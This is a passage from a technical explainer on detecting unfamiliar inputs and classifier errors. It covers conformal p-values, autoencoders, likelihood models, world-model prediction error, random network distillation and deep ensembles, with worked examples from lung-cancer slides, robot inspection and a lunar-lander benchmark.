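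An inequality from *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022), a study of programs that label how the parts of a text relate, shows what is missing. Write $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ for error rates on the old and new sources, and $D_{\text{old}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ for the rates at which $f$ and $g$ disagree. Then

$$R_{\text{new}}(f)-R_{\text{old}}(f)\;\le\;R_{\text{old}}(g)+R_{\text{new}}(g)+|D_{\text{new}}-D_{\text{old}}|.$$

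The disagreement rates can be measured without labels. But even if they are equal on the old and new sources, the bound on how much $f$ gets worse includes $R_{\text{new}}(g)$, the second model's error on the new source. If $g$ errs on 2% of old inputs and 50% of new ones, the error of $f$ may have risen by as much as 52 percentage points while the disagreement rate stayed the same.

### What a useful score has to do

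A score is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs if it is low on fresh familiar inputs, can be computed without the correct label, and rises on unfamiliar inputs. Actual error fails the second condition because computing it requires the label. Testing whether an image lies outside the convex hull of the training images needs no labels, but it flags nearly every fresh familiar image. A score that is always zero meets the first two conditions but detects nothing because it never rises.

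Generalisation within the training distribution guarantees a low score on new familiar inputs only if low error keeps that score low, as it does for disagreement. It does not guarantee high confidence, for example, because a classifier could label every photograph correctly while assigning the right class a probability of just 51%. It also does not guarantee that the score will rise on unfamiliar inputs. That depends on the model and the inputs, and cannot be established by testing on held-out familiar data.

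### Fixing the false-alarm rate for any score

The bound on disagreement comes from the models' error rates. A more general method limits false alarms for any score, even one with no connection to error. The builders set aside $n$ familiar examples that they did not use to construct the score. Statisticians call these calibration examples, although they have nothing to do with whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. For a new input $x$, the conformal p-value is

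$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $s$ is the score and $\#$ counts the calibration examples that score at least as high as the new input. The detector flags $x$ if $p(x)$ is at most some chosen level $\alpha$. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give outliers low scores, so their inequality points the other way.

With 99 calibration photographs and $\alpha=5\%$, the detector flags a new image if at most four of the photographs score as high or higher, which puts the image among the top five of 100. If the new image is also familiar, the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Each image is then equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest, and so on, so the new image is in the top five with a probability of 5%, or less if there are ties.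 *ConfHit* (2026) explains that the score can be any function, provided that its training is independent of the calibration data and the new input.

Even a random score would give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would detect only 5% of unfamiliar inputs, because random numbers are no higher on average for aeroplanes than for cats.

Disagreement can also serve as the score, with a value of 1 if the two classifiers disagree and 0 if they agree. If they disagree on three of the 99 calibration photographs, a new disagreement has a p-value of 4% and raises an alarm at the 5% level. If they disagree on seven, the p-value is 8%, so the detector never raises an alarm. Less reliable classifiers can therefore make detection impossible at that level, although the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

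The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a team has only one. Bates and colleagues show how the false-alarm rate varies from set to set. With 100 calibration examples and a target of 10%, about one team in 18 gets a rate above 15%. With 1,600 examples, even a rate above 12% is very unlikely. They also construct adjusted p-values that are valid for most individual teams. With 1,000 calibration examples, ensuring valid results for at least 90% of teams raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. This stronger guarantee makes the detector miss more outliers.

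Combining the p-values of a batch also requires care, because they all depend on the same calibration set. If that set's scores are unusually low by chance, every new image looks suspicious. Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

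When outliers are rare, most alarms can be false even at a low false-alarm rate, so one may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that it keeps the expected share of false alarms below $\alpha$ even though the p-values share a calibration set, although again only on average over calibration sets. To flag 50 of 10,000 inputs at $\alpha=10\%$, the procedure needs 50 p-values of at most 0.0005. Since no conformal p-value is smaller than $1/(n+1)$, this requires at least 1,999 calibration examples and a score that ranks the unfamiliar inputs above nearly all of those examples.

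### Why good generalisation still matters

Generalisation matters because, even though any score can have a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold needed to achieve it depends on how the model handles fresh familiar inputs. Suppose the scores of unfamiliar images are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. If 95% of fresh pet photographs score below 0.2, the builders can set the threshold there and detect 87.5% of the unfamiliar images. An overfitted classifier often has low confidence on fresh pet photographs too. If the threshold has to rise to 0.6 to keep 95% of them below it, the detection rate falls to 37.5%.

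The builders would not notice the problem if they set the threshold on training images, because an overfitted model can handle those perfectly. In the extreme case, the network that memorised random labels did no better than guessing on new images, so nobody could use its errors to tell a new image of a familiar kind from one of an aeroplane.

*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found a strong correlation between classifiers' accuracy on known classes and their ability to detect images from unknown ones. Greater accuracy therefore did not appear to make classifiers too specialised in their known classes to recognise a new one. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the correlation held across a variety of architectures and training objectives. The evidence concerns new categories, so it does not show that accurate models also detect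 changes of lighting or equipment. The correlation may also arise because better internal features improve both accuracy and detection, without either one causing the other.

### An application to lung-cancer slides

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*) describes TRUECAM, a system that combines an OOD detector with a conformal method. TRUECAM distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on scanned slides of tissue. Because the scans are so large, it cuts them into tiles, classifies each tile with a network and averages the results. TRUECAM modifies the network so that different inputs stay apart in its internal features, and it discards tiles that look much the same in both cancers.

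For each remaining tile, the system takes the higher of the network's two cancer probabilities. The OOD score is 1 minus the average of these values. If the system accepts a slide, a conformal step produces a set of possible diagnoses, which should include the correct one for 95% of patients. When the set contains both cancers, the system abstains. The OOD alarm uses a separate threshold, but the conformal guarantee still depends on the alarm, because the guarantee holds only if new slides are exchangeable with the calibration slides.

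The researchers simulated a laboratory that submits slides of non-cancerous lung tissue by mistake. They mixed familiar and unfamiliar slides in equal numbers. With the OOD alarm off, the prediction set contained the correct diagnosis in only 47.7% of cases, roughly as expected, since neither possible answer is right for the unfamiliar half. The figure rose to 93.1% when the alarm was on, with a threshold that caught 98.0% of the unfamiliar slides.

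The OOD score had a high AUROC of 0.960, but the threshold that caught 98.0% of the unfamiliar slides also rejected 13.1% of the familiar ones. In the simulation, about 88% of the alarms were correct. If only 1% of slides were unfamiliar, the same threshold would give 98 correct alarms and about 1,300 false ones among 10,000 slides, so only 7% of the alarms would be correct.

They also warn that a threshold chosen on one set of unfamiliar slides may not work for others. To allow for unfamiliar slides that go undetected, they added a step that enlarges the sets of diagnoses as the expected share of such slides grows. This kept the share of sets with the correct diagnosis close to 95% at every mixture they tried, but it also led to more abstentions. They have not yet tested how pathologists would deal with these abstentions in a clinic.

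The best score differed between models. For the network described above, the score based on class probabilities had an AUROC of 0.960, against 0.910 for the score based on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. For CONCH, a larger model trained on many kinds of tissue slides, the uncertainty score did better, with 0.993 against 0.854. Both models distinguished the two cancers well, so the builders could not have used accuracy on familiar slides to choose between the scores.

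In an earlier preprint with almost the same title, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used slides of cancers from other organs as the unfamiliar inputs. The plain network diagnosed 84.3% of patients correctly and reached an AUROC of 0.876 for OOD detection. The modified features raised these figures to 87.5% and 0.898. Removing the ambiguous tiles raised accuracy further and brought the AUROC to 0.949. These results fit the pattern that more accurate classifiers are better detectors, although each change also altered how the detection score worked.

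TRUECAM's abstentions also help with familiar slides. In one test without unfamiliar slides, the system abstained on about 15 patients, and the number of wrong diagnoses fell from 14 to fewer than four. Even a perfect OOD detector would not have flagged any of these patients.

### Familiar or not, right or wrong

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the classifier can be right or wrong about it. For the cat-dog classifier, with 2% errors on familiar images and 50% on unfamiliar ones, 10,000 inputs divide like this:

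| Input | Classifier | Number | Perfect OOD detector | Perfect error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | 9,702 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Familiar | Wrong | 198 | Accepts | Flags |
| Unfamiliar | Right | 50 | Flags | Accepts |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | 50 | Flags | Flags |

The perfect OOD detector catches only 50 of the 248 errors, or 20%, and half of the inputs it flags were answered correctly. If half of all inputs were unfamiliar, it would catch 96% of the errors. How well OOD detection can substitute for error detection therefore depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

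Guérin and colleagues argue that the purpose of monitoring a classifier for safety is to catch its errors, and that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is only a proxy for this. The proxy assumes that a network classifies inputs correctly when they resemble its training data and incorrectly when they don't. In their simulations, a perfect OOD detector missed a larger share of errors when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or manipulated by an attacker than when they showed new classes. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

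They then compared six real monitors on 27 OOD datasets with two networks each, and the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which flags an image if its internal features fall outside the range found in the training data, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD images. Someone who chose a monitor by its published OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

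The distinction also matters for how to build a monitor. Builders usually fit it to all the training images, including the few that the network gets wrong, so it learns to treat images like those as safe. Leaving out the misclassified images takes almost no extra effort. When Guérin and colleagues did this, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were still correct.

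Disagreement between two classifiers is more directly a sign of error than of unfamiliarity. In the earlier example, 396 of the 436 disagreements were on familiar images and so counted as false alarms, but at least one classifier was wrong in each. Since each classifier errs on at most 2% of familiar images, 396 disagreements are possible only if each is wrong on 198 of those images. A person reviewing them would find the classifier in use wrong half the time, so the review may well be worth the effort.

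Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch on test sets that include OOD images. This is sensible advice for comparing monitors, because researchers can count the errors when the test images are labelled. But they still need to consider where inputs come from. Shafaei and colleagues point out that a monitor trained to predict a classifier's errors is itself a learned model, so its reliability also depends on inputs coming from the distribution its builders tested it on. A monitor that catches 95% of errors on a mixture of pet photographs, cartoons and aeroplanes may catch far fewer when the unfamiliar images are X-rays.

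## When can a model's prediction error be measured without labels?

We can measure a model's prediction error without labels when the data itself provides the correct answer. If a model reconstructs a photograph from a compressed version, we can compare the result with the original, pixel by pixel. If it predicts the next frame of a video, we can compare its prediction with the actual frame a fraction of a second later. A detector can use the model's error on such a task as its score.

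The builders train the model on familiar inputs and set the alarm threshold on held-out familiar inputs, as with any other score. Because the score is the prediction error itself, good generalisation keeps it low on familiar inputs. The error may or may not rise on unfamiliar ones.

### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder consists of two networks that the builders train together. The encoder $g$ compresses an input of $n$ numbers into a code of $d$ numbers, with $d<n$, and the decoder $h$ turns the code back into an input. Training minimises the reconstruction error,

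$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat x_j)^2,\qquad \hat x=h(g(x)).$$

An autoencoder's code is too small to describe every possible input, so the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in its training data. It should reconstruct inputs without those regularities poorly. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes one trained on 60,000 handwritten digits that fails to reconstruct a picture of a shoe.

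Reconstruction error can miss inputs far from the training data if they follow the same regularity. Suppose the training points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). An encoder that averages the two coordinates and a decoder that outputs the average twice will reconstruct all three perfectly. The point (1, 3) is encoded as 2 and reconstructed as (2, 2), with an error of 1 in each coordinate, so a detector can flag it. But (1000, 1000) is reconstructed with no error, so the detector misses it.

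Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder has this weakness. Such an autoencoder projects each input onto a flat $d$-dimensional surface, which runs along the directions in which the training data vary most. Let the columns of $V$ be unit vectors in those directions, at right angles to each other. With the data centred on zero, the reconstruction of an input $a$, written as a row, is $aVV^{T}$. Any point on the surface has the form $a=cV^{T}$, and since $V^{T}V$ is the identity matrix,

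$$aVV^{T}=cV^{T}VV^{T}=cV^{T}=a.$$

The surface extends without limit, so it contains points with zero error at any distance from the training data. Bouman and Heskes also found anomalies that non-linear autoencoders reconstructed almost perfectly, both in small artificial datasets and in real images.

This weakness is hard to remove without losing the generalisation that makes the detector usable. The point (2.5, 2.5) was not in the training set either, but the detector has to accept it if it comes from the same source. The three training points don't show where the line should end. The detector also can't reject everything outside the convex hull of the training data, because in high dimensions nearly all familiar inputs lie outside it.

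An autoencoder with a large enough code may learn to copy any input, and Bouman and Heskes cite a 2024 study in which a sufficiently small code prevented this. Shrinking the code does not help in the diagonal example, where the code is already a single number and the autoencoder can still reconstruct points arbitrarily far along the line. Examining the code as well as the error would catch (1000, 1000), because its code is 1000, far from the training codes of 1, 2 and 3. In more complex data, however, anomalies can have codes close to those of familiar inputs, and Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances between codes do not always reveal anomalies. Researchers have also added a memory of typical training examples to the autoencoder, which limits what it can rebuild but makes its reconstruction of familiar inputs much worse.

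### How likely is this image?

A generative model describes the distribution of the inputs themselves. It assigns each input $x$ a probability density $p(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and training raises the average log density of the training examples. The detector's score is the negative log-likelihood, which researchers often divide by the number of dimensions $D$ to get bits per dimension:

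$$-\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x;\theta).$$

A low density should mean that the training set contained few similar inputs, so a classifier trained on the same data had little to learn from there. Researchers had recommended this check since at least 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that it can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on one collection of images and computed its scores on another:

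| Training images | Score on fresh images from the same source | Score on images from another source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (photographs of house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images had lower scores, meaning the model gave them higher likelihoods. For the house numbers, the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 dimensions. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so the result was not caused by a few odd images. A detector that flags high scores would therefore do worse than chance.

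Two other kinds of generative model trained on images of animals and vehicles also gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

Glow is a flow, a model that transforms each image $x$ into a point $z=f(x)$ with a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Its log-likelihood has two terms:

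$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second term measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$, and it was responsible for the high likelihood of the house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore built a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image. The house numbers still had the higher likelihood, so stretching could not fully explain the result.

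They then approximated the log density by a quadratic function around the average image. If the old and new images have the same average, the difference between their mean log-likelihoods is roughly

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[H\,(\Sigma_{\text{new}}-\Sigma_{\text{train}})\right],$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the log density and the two $\Sigma$ are the covariance matrices of the images. In one dimension, take a model that has learned a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log density is a constant minus $x^2/2$. The training data average $-1/2$ on the second part, and new data with mean 0 and variance $1/4$ average only $-1/8$, so the new data are "more likely".

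House-number photographs fit this description because their pixel values have a similar average to those of CIFAR-10 but vary less. Summed over all pixels, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues write that the house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10. They confirmed the role of variance by making images greyer, which raised the images' likelihood. They acknowledge that the approximation is crude, and their calculation for these two collections covers only the version of Glow with constant stretching.

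A biased coin makes the result seem less strange. If a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But real sequences contain about 60 heads, because far more sequences have about 60 heads than have 100. Images of a single colour are like the sequence of 100 heads. They had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension, although they look nothing like photographs of animals.

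A detector could flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, which would catch the house numbers. But if greying an image raises its likelihood, then increasing the contrast of a house number presumably lowers it, perhaps into the normal range for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that the models capture low-level pixel statistics rather than what the images show. They also note that other researchers had detected unfamiliar images with the same kinds of model by using different measures or including outliers in training.

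### Familiar events that stay unpredictable

A model of an environment predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to plan. The system acts, observes what happens and computes

$$\left\|s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}\right\|^2,$$

the squared distance between the observed state and the predicted one. This score can reveal a fault even when every single state looks ordinary. If a spacecraft's engine has lost power, its position and speed may be perfectly familiar, but its speed changes too little when the engine fires.

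However, prediction errors have causes other than unfamiliarity. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: the model may have seen few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple, or training may have failed to find the best available model. Only the first is a sign of an unfamiliar input.

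Random outcomes cause errors that no amount of data removes. If a model predicts a fair coin toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, its best single prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many it has seen. This is known as the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a program rewarded for finding states it predicts badly keeps returning to a television showing static.

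Familiar events that are inherently unpredictable force a detector to use a higher threshold. Suppose that most familiar events have errors below 0.05, but one in ten is as unpredictable as a coin toss and has an error of 0.25. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the builders must set the threshold above 0.25. The detector then misses every unfamiliar event with an error of 0.2, although that is more than four times the error of most familiar events. An autoencoder that generalises too far also misses unfamiliar inputs, but it does so because their scores are too low, not because some familiar inputs have high scores.

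One remedy is to let the model predict a range of outcomes. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, use a detector that draws $K$ sample predictions from each of $M$ models and keeps the smallest error:

$$\min_{m,k}\left\|s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\right\|^2.$$

If each of ten samples is "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, the chance that none of them matches the real toss is about 0.1%, so the coin rarely raises the score. But when there are many widely spread predictions, one will probably lie close to whatever happens, so even something new can get a low score.

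Another remedy is to reward or flag improvement in prediction instead of error. A model gets better at predicting something new as it sees more of it, but not at predicting static. Burda and colleagues point out that measuring this improvement takes a lot of computation, and chose a prediction task without randomness instead.

### Learning to imitate a random network

Random network distillation uses two networks. The target network $f$ has random parameters that never change, and it turns each input into a list of numbers. The builders train the predictor $\hat f$ to reproduce those numbers on familiar inputs, and the score is the squared error

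$$\left\|\hat f(x;\theta)-f(x)\right\|^2.$$

The target network's outputs have no meaning, but they are a fixed function of the input, so the right answer is never random. The predictor can also be given the same design as the target network, so that some setting of its parameters would reproduce the target exactly. The remaining causes of error are then a lack of similar training examples and imperfect training. Television static can still be hard for the predictor because every frame is different, but the difficulty no longer comes from an unpredictable answer.

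Burda and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, varying the other digit's share while keeping the total number of images fixed. They then measured the error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased, as a measure of novelty should.

Their main purpose was to help game-playing programs explore. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which points are rare, a program that received only the prediction error as its reward consistently found more than half of the rooms. The error also jumped at events such as picking up a torch for the first time. This is good evidence that the error tracks novelty in that game. Detection requires a more accurate signal than exploration does, though, because many false alarms soon make a detector useless, whereas exploring a few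 boring places wastes little time.

If the predictor learned to copy the target exactly, its error would be zero on every input and it would detect nothing. Burda and colleagues argue from the digit experiment that ordinary training does not generalise that far. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes the gradual disappearance of the signal as a serious drawback of the method and attributes it to the predictor's generalisation. In a game, some of this decline is desirable because the program has seen more of the game. For a detector, the decline is a reason to check that further training has not also lowered the error on unfamiliar inputs.

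The method also depends on the random target's outputs varying between inputs. Burda and colleagues rescale the inputs because otherwise the outputs may hardly vary, and the predictor could then succeed almost everywhere by outputting a constant. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes the prediction error as an unnormalised distance that, unlike a count of visits, has no clear interpretation. This matters less for detection, where the threshold comes from held-out familiar inputs.

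In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the idealised case of infinitely wide networks, the expected squared error of random network distillation is proportional to the variance among the predictions of separately initialised networks.

A low error on the random task does not mean that a classifier is right, because the predictor also learns the training images that the classifier mislabels. The same holds for reconstruction error and likelihood. Next-state prediction error is more directly useful when the system plans with the same model, because it then measures a mistake in the model the system uses to choose its actions.

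### Reading gauges with a robot

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) compares reconstruction error with next-frame prediction error. The paper's system monitors the camera of a walking robot that inspects gauges. Each ten-second video shows a good view of the gauge (a success), a known kind of failure such as an obstructed view, or an unfamiliar problem such as glare, shadows or blur.

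Ho and colleagues used a large network that NVIDIA had already trained to turn each video frame into a compact code and the code back into a frame. They left this network unchanged and trained two small world models, which predict the next frame's code from the current frame's code. They trained one on 14 videos of successes and the other on 14 videos of failures.

A video's score under a world model is the model's largest error on any pair of consecutive frames. The researchers set each model's threshold so that 90% of the calibration videos of its own kind score below it, using 45 successes for the success model and 37 failures for the failure model. A video counts as a success if it scores below only the success model's threshold, as a known failure if it scores below only the failure model's, and as unfamiliar if it scores below neither.

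| Score | Unfamiliar videos recognised (of 53) | Failures recognised (of 37) | Successes recognised (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next code | 48 (91%) | 34 (92%) | 41 (91%) |
| Reconstruction error | 26 (49%) | 18 (49%) | 18 (40%) |

Ho and colleagues attribute the poor result for reconstruction to the training of NVIDIA's network, which had learned to rebuild video so well that its errors contained little sign of trouble even when the video showed a failure. Compressing the images further before they reached the network did not solve the problem (45%, 51% and 42% were recognised). The world models had learned only from a few videos of gauges, which probably explains why their predictions failed when the view was unusual. Broad training makes reconstruction error less useful for detecting unfamiliar images because the network learns to rebuild those well too.

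The 91% depends heavily on the threshold. When the researchers raised it so that 95% of the calibration videos fell below it, the system recognised 77% of the unfamiliar videos and 76% of the successes. When they set it at the highest calibration error, the system recognised none of the unfamiliar videos or failures and 9% of the successes, presumably because almost every video fell below both thresholds. Ho and colleagues judged 90% the best choice after comparing results on the test videos, so the 91% is probably somewhat optimistic for a new site. All the videos come from two sites and a single month.

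With the 95% threshold, the outcome could be identified from the prediction error about two to three and a half seconds earlier, on average, than by a human observer. But in the demonstration on the robot, one classification took about three minutes, mainly because the models ran on a remote computer.

### Faults in a simulated lander

OOD-RL-Bench compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in *LunarLander*, a game in which a program lands a spacecraft. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. They introduced each fault at step 166 of 20 further flights. Some faults corrupted the sensor readings, and others changed how the spacecraft moved.

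Scores can also rise during a normal flight because the craft is getting closer to the ground. A detector that reacted only to the time would then appear to find a fault that starts mid-flight. To prevent this, the researchers compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a normal flight. This lowered the next-state detector's average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.874, which was still the highest of the eight detectors. The autoencoder reached 0.705.

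The next-state detector was strongest where the fault changed the motion. When the fault enlarged every change of state by a constant factor, the detector scored 0.927, and 0.608 when the fault was an eighth as severe. It also ranked first for delayed sensor readings, but scored only 0.697. Each delayed reading is an ordinary state from a few steps earlier, so it looks familiar on its own.

Its lowest AUROC, 0.636, was for a fault that affected the motion only when the main engine fired. The labels may partly explain the low score, because the benchmark counts every step after the fault began as abnormal, including steps when the main engine was off and the spacecraft moved normally.

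A good AUROC did not lead to quick alarms. Mittag and colleagues set the next-state detector's threshold at the highest error on held-out normal steps. The average delay between the start of the fault and the first alarm was 272 steps, close to the maximum of 334, which they recorded when there was no alarm. For the constant change in the motion, the delay was 297 steps despite an AUROC of 0.927. A detector based on simple statistics of the last few steps had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 for this fault but raised the alarm after 27 steps.

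The same rule, which sets the threshold at the highest error in the calibration set, had left the inspection robot unable to recognise unfamiliar videos. That error never falls as the set grows, so with thousands of steps a single freak event may determine the threshold. If the threshold were lowered enough for the next-state detector to flag 95% of the abnormal steps, the detector would also flag 38% of the normal ones, averaged over the nine faults. All of these results come from one game and one trained program, and Mittag and colleagues present them mainly as a demonstration of the benchmark.

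### When the action has not happened yet

The next-state error can be measured only after the system has acted, so a robot cannot use it to check in advance whether a sharp left turn is safe. It has to judge the action from the model's prediction, commonly by computing how unusual the predicted next state looks. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal condition under which such a detector accepts an action whose outcome the model predicts badly.

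Start from an action that the training data contain, and let $d$ be the distance from it to a new action. The condition involves five quantities:

- The true outcome changes by at least $m$ for each unit of $d$.
- The predicted outcome changes by at most $L$ for each unit of $d$, with $L<m$.
- The score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the predicted outcome.
- The score of the familiar action lies $\gamma$ below the threshold.
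- The model's prediction error for the familiar action is $\varepsilon_0$.

These rates need to hold only for actions closer than some distance $r$. As the new action moves away from the familiar one, the true outcome moves at least $md$ and the prediction at most $Ld$. The prediction error is therefore at least $(m-L)d-\varepsilon_0$. Meanwhile, the score rises by at most $KLd$, so the detector still accepts the action as long as $KLd\le\gamma$. Both things happen, with an error above any chosen level $E$, whenever

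$$\frac{E+\varepsilon_0}{m-L}\;<\;d\;\le\;\min\left\{r,\frac{\gamma}{KL}\right\}.$$

For example, let $m=1$, $L=0.1$, $K=1$, $\gamma=0.05$, $\varepsilon_0=0.02$ and $r=1$. At distance 0.4 from the familiar action, the prediction error is at least 0.34, or 17 times the error for the familiar action, but the score rises by at most 0.04, which is too little to trigger an alarm. This range of undetected errors widens as the model's response to a change of action weakens.

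The condition is sufficient for a detector to fail, but not necessary. In this form, it applies only to scores that depend on the action through the predicted next state. An error the detector accepts is also not necessarily dangerous. But the condition does occur in practice, especially when the training data contain no accidents.

Yu and colleagues trained a model on simulated drives around an obstacle, leaving out every collision. The data included many positions near the obstacle but little variety of steering there, since most other steering would have caused a crash. The model's predictions there hardly changed with the steering. As the steering became less like the training data, a score based on the distance to known outcomes stayed below its threshold on average. As with the classifier trained only on bright dogs and dark cats, the training data did not determine the answer.

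To fix this, they add a penalty during training when the predictions change too little with the action. The penalty is $\max(0,\,g-\|J\|^2)$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted next state with respect to the action and $g$ is a target for $\|J\|^2$. They apply it only where the training data are dense, because making the model more sensitive to the action elsewhere could amplify its errors.

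In one test of this, a program steered at random, and any action the detector rejected was replaced. With the distance-based score, the share of simulated drives without a collision rose from 60% to 80% over 200 trials. With the best score tested, it rose from 91% to 96% in simulation and from 90% to 100% on a real robot, though the robot result comes from only 50 trials. In another simulated test, a robotic arm pulled the middle block from a stack of three. It failed in 24.3% of trials without a detector, 19.6% with a detector based on the ordinary model, and 15.0% with the penalty.

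The penalty makes the model's predictions for untried actions differ more from its predictions for familiar ones, so the detector is more likely to reject them. The predictions may still be wrong, because the penalty gives the model no information about what happens when the robot steers at the obstacle.

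## What does disagreement between models reveal?

If the training data do not determine the answer for an input, two models that fit the data equally well can give different answers. Disagreement between them is therefore a sign of such an input.

### Two models that fit the same points

Take again the training points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), now with correct outputs 1, 2 and 3, and a model that predicts $ax_1+bx_2$. Every choice of weights with $a+b=1$ fits all three points perfectly, so the data fix the sum of the weights but not their difference. Two such models, with first weights $a$ and $a'$, give predictions that differ by

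$$(a-a')(x_1-x_2).$$

With $a=0.7$ and $a'=0.2$, both models predict 2 for the point (2, 2). For (3, 1), they predict 2.4 and 1.4. Their predictions also match for (1000, 1000), so disagreement doesn't flag that point as unfamiliar, just as reconstruction error didn't.

Whether the two models end up with different weights depends on their training. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Since $x_1=x_2$ at every training point, each step changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so $a-b$ keeps its starting value. Two models that start from different random weights therefore end up with different weights. If both start from zero, both end at (0.5, 0.5) and agree on every input, even though the training data still don't determine the answer for (3, 1).

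### Deep ensembles

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles, which consist of several networks, often five, trained on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and processes the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities.

One possible score is the share of inputs on which the networks disagree. Another is the entropy of the averaged probabilities $\bar p_c$,

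$$-\sum_c \bar p_c\log \bar p_c,$$

which is highest when the average is spread evenly over the classes. If one network gives "dog" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and the entropy is at its maximum. It is also at its maximum if both networks give 50%, so entropy does not separate disagreement from doubt that the networks share.

Networks differ more if they also have different designs, training data or training objectives. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared image models that differ in these ways. For each image, they used each model's internal features to find the 50 most similar images in a reference collection, and measured agreement as the share of these neighbours that the models had in common. They then trained a small network to predict this agreement from the features of one model alone. Its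 predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.70 to 0.77, so disagreement depends on the image and is not just noise. Such a predictor could remove the need to run several models, though it may fail on unfamiliar images.

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights have the same training data and design, so they may all rely on brightness and make the same mistake about a dark dog. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, by Tom Ginsberg, Zhongyuan Liang and Rahul Krishnan, cites a large 2019 comparison in which deep ensembles generally gave the best uncertainty estimates. The estimates of every method, including ensembles, got worse as the data shifted further from the training distribution.

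### Training a model to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan therefore train new models to disagree with the original classifier. Their test, Detectron, measures how easily a new model can contradict the classifier on a batch of new inputs while still predicting well on familiar ones. For example, a classifier that relies on brightness answers "cat" for a batch of dark dogs. A new model can contradict it by relying on shape without losing accuracy on the training data, because both rules give the same labels there. For a batch of new bright dogs, a new model can answer "cat" only by breaking a rule that the training data support.

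Let $f$ be the original classifier and $g$ the new model. On the training examples, $g$ has the usual loss. On each of the $n$ unlabelled inputs in the batch, it has the loss

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}-\log g_c(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of classes and $g_c(x)$ is the probability that $g$ assigns to class $c$. This loss is small when $g$ spreads its probability over the classes that $f$ did not choose. With two classes, it amounts to training on the opposite label.

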